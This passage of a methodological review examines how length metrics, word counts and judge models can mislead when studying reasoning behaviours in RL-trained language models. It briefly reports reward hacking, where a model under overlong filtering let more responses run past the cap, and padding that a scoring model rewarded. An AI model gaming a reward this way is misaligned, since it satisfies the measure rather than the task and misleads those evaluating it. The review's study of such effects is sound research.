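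In a more extreme case, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that depended only on length, so shorter responses scored higher whether or not the answer was right. They tested it on AIME 2024 with a cap of about 4,000 tokens and eight responses to each of the 30 problems. The table gives their results at the start and at the most accurate checkpoint. The last two rows are calculated from the two identities, assuming a cap of exactly 4,096.

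| | Start | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.25% | 42.9% |
| Clip ratio | 98.3% | 47.1% |
| Mean response length | 4,092 | 3,073 |
| Average stopped length | about 3,850 | about 2,160 |
| Accuracy of finished responses | 75% (3 of 4) | 81% (103 of 127) |

Four finished responses are far too few to give a reliable starting figure. Still, the reward contained no information about which answers were right, so the training can hardly have taught the model new mathematics. The model had been failing because its responses were cut off at the length limit. The improvement was temporary, and continued training on the same reward made the model collapse.

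If accuracy and verification both rise during the first hundred steps, researchers should not credit the gain to verification until they have checked how much of it remains among finished responses, ideally on problems that both checkpoints finish.

Cut-off responses are sometimes correct, however. *OctoThinker* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Base and found that the average length of its correct responses rose sharply, to as much as 4,096 tokens. The model typically gave its final answer at the beginning and then repeated itself until it hit the cap, and the grading program evidently accepted these answers. Restricting a length curve to correct responses would therefore not have removed the problem, and the Skywork identity does not apply to a run like this.

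### What the average stopped length leaves out

Leaving out cut-off responses removes gibberish, but also the longest genuine reasoning. Suppose the cap is 8,000 tokens, and 80 responses have 1,000 tokens each while 20 have 7,000. All of them finish, so the average stopped length is 2,200 tokens. With more training, the 20 long responses grow past the cap and are cut off, while the others stay the same. The average stopped length falls to 1,000 tokens, even though no response got shorter.

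The later checkpoint in this example has a clip ratio of 20%, an average stopped length of 1,000 and a mean of 2,400. These are the same figures as in the earlier example, where only the clip ratio had changed. A reader can't tell from them whether the clipped fifth of responses is gibberish or careful work cut off before it finished.

Gibberish or a failure to stop is a reasonable guess for why a response was cut off when a base model is early in zero RL training, but a much worse one for models that have already learned to write long solutions. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained such a model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, starting from a small model that had learned to imitate R1. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *FastCuRL*, studied the training logs and found that an 8,000-token cap cut off about 42% of responses at the start of training. Most of these were responses to hard problems that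 needed long solutions, or to problems with many conditions, each of which the model checked over and over. In one problem with many conditions, the task is to find how much money one of five friends has, given their total and several differences between their amounts. The model's response was 74,706 characters long.

In that setting, excluding cut-off responses removes many of those with the most verification. A study that measures verification only in finished responses could find it becoming rarer when it is actually growing and pushing responses over the cap. Word counts can have the same problem. On five additional benchmarks, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models write "wait" per 1,000 tokens of finished responses. Excluding cut-off responses keeps endless repetition of the word from inflating the count, but it may also leave out some real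 reconsideration.

The most direct check is to sample again with a higher cap. If the 20 long responses in the example would have ended at 9,000 tokens, a cap of 16,000 gives an average stopped length of 2,600 and shows the growth. If they still don't end, they are probably stuck. Nohara and colleagues ran this comparison on their versions of the small R1-imitating model and found similar clip ratios at about 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Most of the responses that reached the first limit also reached the second, which means that few were close to finishing.

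Sampling temperature also affects how often a model gets stuck repeating itself. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that reasoning models often loop at low temperatures, where a model mostly picks its most probable next token. Larger models looped less, while small models trained to imitate a larger one looped much more than their teacher. Raising the temperature reduced looping, but responses were still much longer than necessary. Zeng and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-0.5B, after training at a high temperature, often repeated itself when tested without random sampling. Clip ratios are therefore comparable between checkpoints only if the temperature is the same.

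### When a low clip ratio misleads

A response that stops on its own can still contain padding. Wu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems and counted the tokens that came after the final answer. Most of these tokens came from a small share of extremely wordy responses, many containing code. Such responses became rarer as training went on, even though accuracy had stopped improving before step 30 of 93. Total length in such a run may therefore fall while the length of the reasoning stays the same. Counting the tokens before and after the answer separately would show this, but it requires a clearly marked answer.

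Padding can also grow during training. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a separate group at Tencent, trained models on open-ended requests and used a second model to score the responses. The thinking sections of the responses did not get longer, but the answer sections kept growing, apparently because the scoring model gave long answers higher scores. The group fixed this by penalising answers that were much longer than the thinking before them.

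A response can also end before it is complete. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examined Olmo-3-7B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, after further fine-tuning on example solutions. In some responses, the model produced the end-of-response token before closing its reasoning section or giving a separate answer. Such a response counts as finished under the usual definition, so the average stopped length includes its length.

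Some training methods lower the clip ratio by design. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* interrupted long responses at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens by inserting a sentence saying that time was up and the model should answer. If the model then answers and stops, the response doesn't count as clipped, even though the interruption ended its reasoning. A clip ratio from such a run isn't comparable with one from *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

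### The cap as part of the experiment

A cap limits what researchers can see. It also makes training favour responses that fit, because a response cut off before its answer normally earns no reward. *PAEC* (2026), which used a cap of 3,072 tokens, acknowledges this pressure against long responses and reports that the clip ratio started relatively high and then fell rapidly. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) deliberately used a low cap to make a model more concise. This worked well on average but hurt performance more on hard tests such as AIME. More than 45% of training responses were cut off at first, and more than 10% still were after 200 steps.

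Many developers start with a low cap on response length to save computing time and then raise it. The Skywork team's first stage, with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, cut the average response from roughly 12,500 tokens to 5,400. AIME accuracy changed little when the model had 32,000 tokens available. In a related experiment, the team doubled the cap at step 540, and length and accuracy immediately began to rise. Luo and colleagues raised DeepScaleR's cap at steps 1,040 and 1,520.

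*Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied zero RL training to a model with a trillion parameters, doubled the cap every 800 steps, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Response length rose steadily over the first 2,800 steps, while the cap, on that schedule, grew eightfold. The timing and size of the growth in length therefore partly reflect the developers' schedule, and a length curve that doesn't show the cap is easy to misread. The growth isn't merely an artefact, though, because the model still had to learn to use the extra room, and its accuracy improved a great deal.

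The clip ratio also depends on how training treats cut-off responses. One common option, called overlong filtering, excludes them from the update instead of counting them as wrong, which avoids penalising an unfinished solution that might have been right. The Skywork team tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the accuracy of finished responses improved while the clip ratio climbed and overall accuracy fell. They describe this as a form of reward hacking. The clip ratio plausibly climbed because a wrong answer still counted against the model and an unfinished one didn't. Filtering brought no benefit when the team tested the models with enough room to finish.

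Other groups' results are mixed:

- *rStar2-Agent* (2025) found no benefit and more cut-off responses. Many of these were repetitive, and counting them as wrong helped teach the model not to repeat itself.
- *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found clear benefits with a cap of 8,000 tokens. With 20,000, filtering made responses longer and helped less.
- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that filtering helped in stages with a low cap, but that training without it worked better in the last stage, at 32,000 tokens.

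The last two results make sense if a low cap mostly cuts off useful reasoning and a high cap mostly cuts off loops. The Skywork result, at about 8,000 tokens, fits this explanation less well. In any case, two runs that differ only in this choice can have very different clip ratios, so authors should state which they made.

### What to report

Researchers should keep the evaluation cap fixed across checkpoints and set it well above the length of most responses. Nohara and colleagues chose a training cap of about 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of responses would exceed it at the start of training. Researchers should also report the clip ratio and average stopped length together for each benchmark, because either can mislead alone.

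The median length of all responses is also useful. A response cut off at the cap M has a true length of at least M, so as long as fewer than half of the responses hit the cap, the median is the same wherever the cut-off ones would have ended. In the example with 80 short and 20 long responses, the median stays at 1,000, while the average stopped length falls misleadingly from 2,200 to 1,000. The median misses the growth in the longest fifth, but the 90th percentile shows it, rising from 7,000 to at least 8,000. Medians are especially useful for base models, whose response lengths vary widely. In the first ten training steps of Nohara and colleagues' Qwen3-1.7B-Base run, the standard deviation of response length was 1.53 times the mean, compared with 0.68 times for the model that had learned to imitate R1.

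The logging code is also worth checking because it can distort the average length. Nohara and colleagues tried a method that samples 16 responses and trains on the eight shortest. Responses seemed shorter than usual early in training because the software computed the average after discarding the eight longest.

Finally, someone should read a sample of the cut-off responses rather than rely on automatic detectors of repeated phrases. *rStar2-Agent* found that these detectors also flagged careful reasoning, which often repeats phrases for good reasons. The table lists common combinations of the two measures, assuming a fixed cap.

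| Clip ratio | Average stopped length | What it suggests | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and steady | Rises | Longer finished responses, through reasoning or padding | Count tokens before and after the answer; label behaviours |
| Rises | Steady | Loops, gibberish or long reasoning that ran out of room | Read cut-off responses; test with a higher cap |
| Rises | Falls | The longest responses may have crossed the cap | Compare medians and 90th percentiles |
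| High | Swings up and down | Unstable training | Read responses from several checkpoints |
| Falls | Steady or rises | The model is learning to stop | Check whether accuracy also rose among finished responses |
| Falls | Falls | The model is fitting its work into the cap or dropping text after the answer | Test accuracy with a higher cap |
| Low | Falls to a few tokens | The model has stopped writing out its reasoning | Look for a reward that short answers can satisfy |

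## Finding behaviours in the text: word lists and judge models

Measures of length can't show what the extra text contains, so researchers also look for reasoning behaviours, either by counting reflection words such as "wait" or by having a judge model label each response. Word counts are easy to compute and exactly reproducible, but a model can write a listed word without reconsidering anything, or reconsider without using one. A judge model can recognise a check however it is worded, but its mistakes are harder to spot. Both measures also tend to rise when responses get longer.

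### DeepSeek's word count

For *DeepSeek-R1*, three experts each suggested words that signal reflection, and DeepSeek-AI merged these into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose 5- to 7-fold over R1-Zero's training.

DeepSeek-AI did not state whether it adjusted the 5- to 7-fold figure for response length, which affects how much the increase means. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct responses to MATH questions were about eight times as long as its base model's. If the figure is a raw count per response, the words became slightly rarer relative to the amount of text, at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times their original rate. If it is already adjusted for length, each response contained 40 to 56 times as many of them. This comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different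 questions. From the wording alone, a raw count seems more likely to me, because DeepSeek-AI writes of a "count" and concludes from it that reinforcement learning plays a key role in generating long chains of tokens, which is a claim about length.

A raw count is still partly informative, because a model that makes six times as many real checks on each problem has changed how it handles problems, however long its responses are. But several of the ten words also have everyday uses. "But" and "however" join all kinds of sentences, and a maths response may "evaluate" an integral or estimate an "error" without reconsidering anything. A response that spells out more algebra will therefore contain more of these words. The list is also in English, while R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response, so the count would change if that mixture changed during training.

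The word "wait" is a better sign of reconsideration, and DeepSeek-AI tracked it separately. It was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this sudden increase as the model's "aha moment". Longer responses alone would not make a nearly absent word common, so something about the writing also changed. The timing is harder to interpret, because the developers doubled the length cap at about step 8,200 and responses immediately got longer. Counts of "wait" per 1,000 tokens just before and after that step would help to separate the effect of length from the change in writing. The model may also have started to write "wait" where it had used another phrase. The count for the full word list rose gradually, which is compatible with both a change of vocabulary and more reconsideration.

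### Choosing the words

Liu and colleagues used a stricter list of 15 terms. They left out "wait" and "try again" because these often appeared in responses that contained no real reflection, especially when a model had gone off topic. Zeng and colleagues tried a third list on DeepSeek-Math-7B. The lists have little in common, as the table shows.

| Source | Terms |
|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | wait, mistake, however, but, retry, error, verify, wrong, evaluate, check |
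| Liu and colleagues | check again, double-check, go over the steps, reanalyze, reassess, recheck, reconsider, re-evaluate (three forms), re-examine (two spellings), rethink, think again, verify again |
| Zeng and colleagues (examples given) | recheck, rethink, try again, wait, alternatively, retry, however |

The first two rows share no terms, so two papers can both report that "reflection words" increased without having counted any of the same words.

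Even the strict list produces false positives. One problem that Liu and colleagues used is to find the lowest positive number that 23 divides exactly and that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 89. The plan in one response is to try a value of k and, if it fails, increase k and "check again". This phrase describes a routine search rather than a re-examination of an earlier step.

The strict list also misses clear cases. Liu and colleagues print three passages to show that DeepSeek-V3-Base reflected before any reinforcement learning. In one, about Pascal's triangle, the model writes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." None of the three contains any of the list's 15 terms. Removing ambiguous words makes each match more trustworthy, but the total becomes a worse measure of how common the behaviour is.

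Different model families also use different phrases. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per model to each of 500 questions at each of ten temperatures, then counted each term in the resulting 40,000 responses per model. The Qwen2.5 models tended to use phrases such as "double-check", "recheck" and "verify again", while Llama models often used "think again". "Re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "verify again" never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses. They suspect that differences in pretraining data explain these patterns. A word list built from Qwen responses would undercount reflection in a DeepSeek model's responses.

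Vocabulary can change within a single training run too. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on the Countdown puzzle, the model at first evaluated its attempts in words, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without commenting on the failures. Counting words from a list would show a decline in checking, although the model was still comparing its results with the target.

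### When the two methods disagree

Zeng and colleagues compared both methods on the DeepSeek-Math-7B run. The share of responses with words from their list stayed low and almost flat, while a judge model found substantially more reasoning behaviours as the run went on. They conclude that keywords are only weakly related to behaviours such as reflection and verification.

The examples that Zeng and colleagues print support the narrower conclusion that their word list suited this model badly, and that a better list might have produced a rising line instead of a flat one. In one solution, the model substitutes its numbers back into the problem, finds an average of 23 instead of the required 42, and writes "Let's try again". They present this as backtracking without any listed keyword, but "try again" is on their list. In two other examples the model writes "Let's check", which their list would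 miss but DeepSeek's would catch. A further example is enumeration, which a list of words for reconsidering was unlikely to detect.

Some of the judge's labels are also doubtful. One solution labelled as verification finds the angle between two lines. Zeng and colleagues say it implicitly verifies its work by recalculating the dot product and the lengths of the vectors, but the printed solution calculates each quantity once and needs all of them for the answer. This looks like ordinary working, so part of the rise may come from responses that contain more working. Zeng and colleagues reviewed the judge's findings by hand, but they give no error rate, and reading only the behaviours it recorded can't reveal the ones it missed.

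The two groups also seem to define verification differently. In another example from Zeng and colleagues, the task is to find how many consecutive terms of a sequence can be prime. The model tests 31, which is prime, and 2,047, which is 23 × 89, and Zeng and colleagues count this as verification. Liu and colleagues discuss a similar response to a question about the greatest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. The model tries 496, rejects it because it isn't a multiple of 3, and moves on to 492. Their judge model labelled this as self-reflection, which they call a mistake. In both responses the model tests candidates because the problem requires it. Whether such tests count can make a large difference to the results on problems that involve a lot of searching.

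### From a response to a number

A judge model needs a prompt that defines the behaviours, usually with sample phrases. The researchers insert a response into the prompt, and the judge returns labels in a fixed format. They repeat this for many responses from each checkpoint and combine the labels into one number. The result depends on the wording of the prompt, the label format, the responses chosen and the method of combining the labels.

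Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each response four times, once per behaviour. The prompt for verification in Countdown included examples such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". The judge counted distinct occurrences of the behaviour, and the researchers averaged these counts over responses. They set the judge's temperature to 0 to make the labels as reproducible as possible. Reproducible labels can still be wrong, and the paper gives no figure for agreement with human readers.

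Zeng and colleagues used the larger GPT-4o as the judge, with a single prompt for all the behaviours, and replaced backward chaining with enumeration. The judge returned a list of the behaviours it found, each with an example from the response, or an empty list if it found none. They then calculated the reasoning behaviour ratio on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. This ratio is the share of responses in which the judge finds a given behaviour at least once.

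The mean count of a behaviour can stay the same while the ratio, the share of responses that contain it, changes. Suppose one of ten responses contains ten checks and the other nine contain none. The mean count is 1 and the ratio is 10%. If each of the ten responses later contains exactly one check, the mean count is still 1, but the ratio is 100%. The mean count measures how much of a behaviour there is overall, so a few responses with many checks can dominate it.

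Zeng and colleagues also instruct the judge to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors" and to watch for unlisted ones. A judge with these instructions will probably count borderline passages as behaviours. The word "beneficial" also confuses whether a response contains a check with whether the check helped. A judge that follows the instruction literally might count a pointless check in a right answer but leave out the same check in a wrong one. The behaviour would then appear to go with accuracy partly because of how the prompt defined it.

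The categories can be loose. The prompt describes subgoal setting as breaking a problem into smaller steps, with the sample phrase "To solve this, we first need to...", so almost any orderly solution could qualify. A base model that starts to answer questions in steps will therefore score higher on subgoal setting, even if it doesn't plan any better.

A low ratio can also mean that the model often failed to attempt the problem. In the angle example, the base model's entire response is a complaint that it doesn't know what "the set of points" means. It contains no verification because there is no solution to verify. If training teaches the model to attempt every problem, all the ratios can rise even if the share of attempts that contain checks stays the same.

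### Requiring both methods to agree

Liu and colleagues dealt with this by giving their judge, GPT-4o-mini, a separate category for responses that were off topic or incoherent. The other categories were attempts without self-reflection, attempts with it, and responses that contained only Python code. They counted self-reflection only where both the judge and the word list found it. This rule removes the "check again" error if the judge recognises the phrase as routine, and the error about 496 because that response contains no listed term.

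The gain from combining the two methods depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose the word list wrongly flags 5% of responses and the judge wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 0.5% of responses. But the judge's prompt lists all 15 terms from the word list as signs of reflection, so a misleading "check again" could easily cause both to flag a response wrongly. In the worst case, the judge also flags every false match from the word list, and the combined error stays at 5%.

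Requiring the word list and the judge to agree also misses real reflection. Liu and colleagues added the judge partly to find reflection that uses no keyword, but the rule discards those cases. If the list catches 40% of real reflection and the judge catches 90%, the two together catch about 36%, assuming independence. The rule therefore suits an argument that a behaviour was present before training, since whatever passes it is fairly trustworthy, but it is a poor way to show that a behaviour was absent.

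Liu and colleagues report the result by question, and a question counts if at least one of its eight responses shows self-reflection. This produces much higher figures than counting the share of responses would. If each response independently has a 5% chance of showing self-reflection, about 34% of questions (1 − 0.95⁸) will count. Such a figure isn't comparable with the reasoning behaviour ratio from another paper.

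### Labelling every step

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, used a more detailed method, in which GPT-5.4 divided each response into steps and gave each step one of eight labels. Four of the labels are the behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues. The others are problem setup, forward reasoning (ordinary deduction), the final answer, and non-productive steps, which repeat something already established. The paper reports each behaviour's share of all steps.

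One study tested Apriel-Base, a 15-billion-parameter model, on 2025 AIME problems before and after reinforcement learning. Despite its name, the model had already learned from worked examples of reasoning, so this wasn't zero RL training, but the comparison is still a useful test of the method.

| Type of step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| Backtracking | 5.6% | 6.4% |
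| Subgoal setting | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Backward chaining | about 0% | 1.0% |
| Non-productive | 21.4% | 14.2% |

Because the shares must add up to 100%, a fall in one category automatically raises others. Leaving out the non-productive steps corrects for this. Verification then rises from 6.7% to 9.4% of the remaining steps, but backtracking rises only from 7.1% to 7.5%. Most of the apparent increase in backtracking came from a drop in repetition elsewhere.

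A judge model may also confuse categories that look similar in the text. Pardinas and colleagues classify deriving an earlier conclusion again as non-productive, but checking an intermediate result as verification. If training made the model introduce its repetitions with "let me verify", the judge might count some of them as verification, and measured verification would increase without any change in what the model does.

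The measured increase also depends on the unit. Responses had about the same number of steps before and after training, but in correct responses each step used about 35% fewer tokens after training. Verification rose about 1.5-fold per step, and would have risen about 2.4-fold per token if steps had shortened by the same proportion in all responses. A paper can report either figure but should state the unit.

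The table below compares the four ways of using a judge.

| Study | Judge | What the judge returns | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | A count for each behaviour | Mean count per response |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o | A list of behaviours with examples | Share of responses with the behaviour |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | One of four categories | Questions with reflection in at least one of eight responses, where the word list agrees |
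| Pardinas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | One of eight labels per step | Share of steps |

### Agreement with human readers

The usual way to test a judge is to have people label some of the same responses. Raw agreement can be misleading, since two readers who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

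A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a person and a judge each find backtracking in 50 of 100 responses and agree on 90 of the 100, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If each finds backtracking in only ten responses and they again agree on 90, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. In the second case, each labels ten responses as backtracking, but only five of those responses are the same. Raw agreement is 90% in both cases, but the judge is much less useful when the behaviour is rare, as it often is in base models.

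*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) provides some of the most detailed figures. Its judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the backtracking steps in responses from 12 reasoning models. Two people labelled 60 of the responses, including 20 that both labelled.

| Problems | Kappa for any backtracking | Kappa for the exact number |
|---|---|---|
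| Competition maths | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Law-school admission logic | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.23 |

The judge and the people agreed fairly well on whether a response backtracked at all, but poorly on how often, partly because it is unclear what to count. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether four suggested approaches in a row are four instances of backtracking, one or none. Exact agreement is also a strict measure, since it treats counts of nine and ten as a complete disagreement. When the researchers instead ranked responses by amount of backtracking, the judge's and people's rankings had a correlation of 0.86 on the maths problems. These results favour the ratio over the mean count for individual responses, though mean counts may still rank models correctly.

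The overall kappa of 0.71 comes from only 60 responses. If chance agreement is about one half, its 95% margin of error is roughly 0.18 either way. The kappa also applies only to one behaviour, one prompt and finished reasoning models, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o recognises verification in the muddled output of a base model.

Changing the judge can change the result too. Roytburg and colleagues ran the same prompt with two other Gemini models and compared each judge with the consensus of the other two. Kappa for any backtracking ranged from 0.44 to 0.71. The lowest value came from the newest of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on maths problems. The researchers had human labels to compare only with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the low value doesn't show that the newest judge was the worst. If a team labelled early checkpoints with one judge and later checkpoints with another, it could mistake disagreement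 between the judges for an effect of training.

Averages over many responses were more stable than individual labels. When Roytburg and colleagues ranked the 12 models by backtracking, the ranking from Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at 0.92 or more with the consensus of the other judges on each set of problems. Averaging reduces random errors but not errors that all the judges share. The judges' prompt listed "wait", "but" and "however" as signs of backtracking, so every judge may have relied on these words too much.

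Language is another possible source of error. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini and prompts adapted from Gandhi and colleagues to count behaviours in the reasoning of QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, on maths problems in many languages. GPT-4o-mini found more of these behaviours when the model reasoned in English than when it reasoned in the language of the question. The model may reason differently in English, or the judge may miss more checks in Swahili or Telugu. Distinguishing between these explanations requires human labels in each language. The same concern applies to models that mix languages, such as R1-Zero.

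### Longer responses and "at least once"

The reasoning behaviour ratio has a built-in dependence on length, because a longer response has more opportunities to contain a behaviour at least once. If each step has a probability p of containing a check, independently of the others, then a response of n steps contains at least one check with probability

ratio = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the ratio is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, with 20 steps and 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%, with 80 steps. The ratio roughly triples even though the model is no more likely to check at any given step.

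Something close to this happened in some real runs. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses became about four times as long, and Zeng and colleagues report that its ratios for verification and enumeration rose about three- to fourfold. They argue that changes in these behaviours account for changes in the average stopped length. Under the formula, longer responses could also raise the ratios, because they give the judge more places to find a behaviour. The comparison is rough, because the length figures cover six benchmarks and the ratios cover only one.

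However, longer responses alone can't explain the jump in Mistral-Small-24B's ratio from almost 0% to about 50%. If a ratio starts at 1% with 20-step responses, quadrupling the length raises it only to about 4%.

Inverting the formula gives an estimate of the probability of a check at each step. Suppose the ratio rises from 10% to 50% while the average response grows from 20 steps to 60. The implied probability per step rises from about 0.53% to 1.15%, so it slightly more than doubles while the ratio increases fivefold. This is an approximation, because checks tend to cluster and lengths vary between responses.

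Rates per step can mislead in the opposite direction. If a model always checks its final answer once, its ratio is 100% at any length, but its rate of checking falls from 5% of steps to 1.25% when its responses grow from 20 steps to 80. Per-step rates suit behaviours that could occur anywhere in a response, such as backtracking, and the ratio suits a check that belongs at the end. Reporting both is safer for most behaviours.

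### Judge errors when a behaviour is rare

A small error rate matters most when the true rate is near zero, which is where claims about absence are decided. Let t be the true share of responses with the behaviour, s the share of those that the judge detects, and f the share of the remaining responses that it wrongly flags. Then

reported ratio = t × s + (1 − t) × f

If the true share t is zero in the base model and the false-positive rate f is 10%, the measured share is 10%. Every positive label is wrong, but a reader might conclude that the base model already had the behaviour. Suppose training then raises the true share to 50% and the judge detects 80% of real cases. The measured share becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. Training introduced the behaviour, but the measurements suggest that it made an existing behaviour 4.5 times as frequent.

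Counting by question makes false positives a bigger problem. If the false-positive rate is 10% per response, the chance of at least one false label among a question's eight responses is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so more than half the questions would appear to show reflection even if no response contained any. Liu and colleagues therefore have a strong reason to combine their judge with a word list before counting by question.

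Longer responses can also produce more false positives. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of steps, it will flag about 10% of 20-step responses and 33% of 80-step responses. The measured rate of checking could then rise convincingly over a run just because responses got longer, even if none of them contained a check. Dividing the number of flagged steps by the total number of steps removes this rise, but the false labels remain, so people also need to read the responses.

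### Getting better measurements

Researchers can reduce the effect of length by publishing rates per step or per 1,000 tokens alongside the ratio, or by comparing responses of similar length from different checkpoints. Steps need a fixed definition, such as one sentence or one line of working, because a judge model that divides the text itself may divide responses from early and late checkpoints differently. Researchers can also report how many responses attempted the problem and calculate the ratios among only those.

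People should label responses from every stage of training that matters to the claim, particularly the start. A random sample is inefficient when a behaviour is rare, since 100 responses will contain only about two examples if the true rate is 2%. Sampling separately from the responses that the judge flagged and those it didn't works better. Suppose the judge flags 120 of 1,000 base-model responses. People read 60 of these and find the behaviour in 15, which implies about 30 real cases among the 120. They also read 60 of the 880 unflagged responses and find none. The best estimate is then 3%, compared with the judge's 12%. But finding none in 60 is compatible with a rate of up to about 5% among the unflagged responses, which could add another 44 cases. Anyone claiming that the behaviour was absent from the unflagged responses would have to read far more of them.

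The judge, its prompt and its settings should stay the same for every checkpoint. Because companies update and withdraw their models, researchers should record the judge's exact version, and keep all the responses so they can relabel the whole run if they have to change the judge. Word lists have an advantage here because they change only when someone edits them. A list is most useful when researchers build it from responses at both the start and the end of training, publish a separate count for each term, and read a sample of the matches.

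Neither the judge model nor the human readers should be told which checkpoint produced a response. The responses should be shuffled and stripped of file names and step numbers, though their style may still reveal a late checkpoint. Whether the answer was correct should also be hidden, since readers may see the same passage as a sensible check in a successful solution and as aimless repetition in a failed one. To avoid biasing the judge, the prompt should describe each behaviour neutrally and present "none found" as an ordinary result.

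## Comparing the trained model with its starting point

A behaviour that appears in half of a trained model's responses may be new, or the base model may already have had it. To find out, researchers need to run the same test, with the same prompt, on the model that training started from. *Understanding Aha Moments* instead compares models that imitate R1 with instruction-tuned models from the same families, because base models often fail to follow the question. This is sensible for comparing writing styles, but it can't show what training added, because neither model in a pair was the starting point of the other.

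### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

In an early pilot study from February 2025, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama-3 series. They tried two prompt templates on each model and kept the one it followed better. They then drew eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 40,000 responses per model, and checked by hand which phrases signalled reflection.

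Liu and colleagues report that the base models in every series except Llama-3 already showed reflection. DeepSeek-Math-7B wrote "let's try again", and Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B wrote "re-evaluate". The Qwen2.5 models reflected most, and reflection tended to become more common as the temperature rose. The researchers also gave the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B a question that an earlier zero RL project had used to illustrate self-correction, and the model already corrected itself. Both examples are anecdotes, but the comparison is a good reason to distrust examples that come without a response from the base model.

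The pilot did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting point. Liu and colleagues tested it in March with the template from R1-Zero's training and found reflective wording in its responses. Two of the three passages they print reconsider earlier work, but in the third the model writes "Aha!" when it introduces a new idea, a trigonometric identity it could use. We also can't tell from this finding how much more often R1-Zero reflects than the base model.

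The pilot listed no reflective phrases for Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama models often wrote "think again" in the equally large follow-up. The phrase may have been noticed in the pilot and judged not to be real reflection, or it may have been missed. Either way, the pilot's result for Llama was less secure than it looked.

### Different base models, different answers

The reasoning behaviour ratios that Zeng and colleagues report vary too much between models to support a single answer about whether reinforcement learning produces new behaviours. The table lists them alongside the findings of Liu and colleagues.

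| Base model | Reflection before training (Liu and colleagues) | Behaviour ratios during training (Zeng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | High from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Not tested | High from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Not tested | Subgoal setting up 4- to 5-fold; verification and enumeration also up |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Yes | Verification and enumeration up 3- to 4-fold from a low level |
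| Llama-3.1-8B | None in the pilot, "think again" in the follow-up | Verification and enumeration up 3- to 4-fold from a low level |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Not tested | Verification and backtracking up from almost 0% to about 50% |
| Mistral-7B | Not tested | Low throughout |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Yes | Not tested |

The two groups agree on the three models they both tested, although they are often cited on opposite sides. Both found that Qwen2.5-7B reflected a lot before reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B reflected less. The apparent conflict comes from two models that were each tested by only one group. Reflection was clearly present in V3-Base, while Zeng and colleagues describe "the emergence of reflection behavior from scratch" in Mistral-Small-24B.

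Mistral-Small-24B is the best candidate here for a behaviour that training created. However, Zeng and colleagues also list it among the models whose verification rose about three- to fourfold. A rise of that size ending at 50% would have started at 12% to 17%, not at almost 0%. The starting rate was evidently low, but it is unclear from the two descriptions whether it was closer to 1% or 15%, and that difference matters a great deal for a claim that the behaviour is new.

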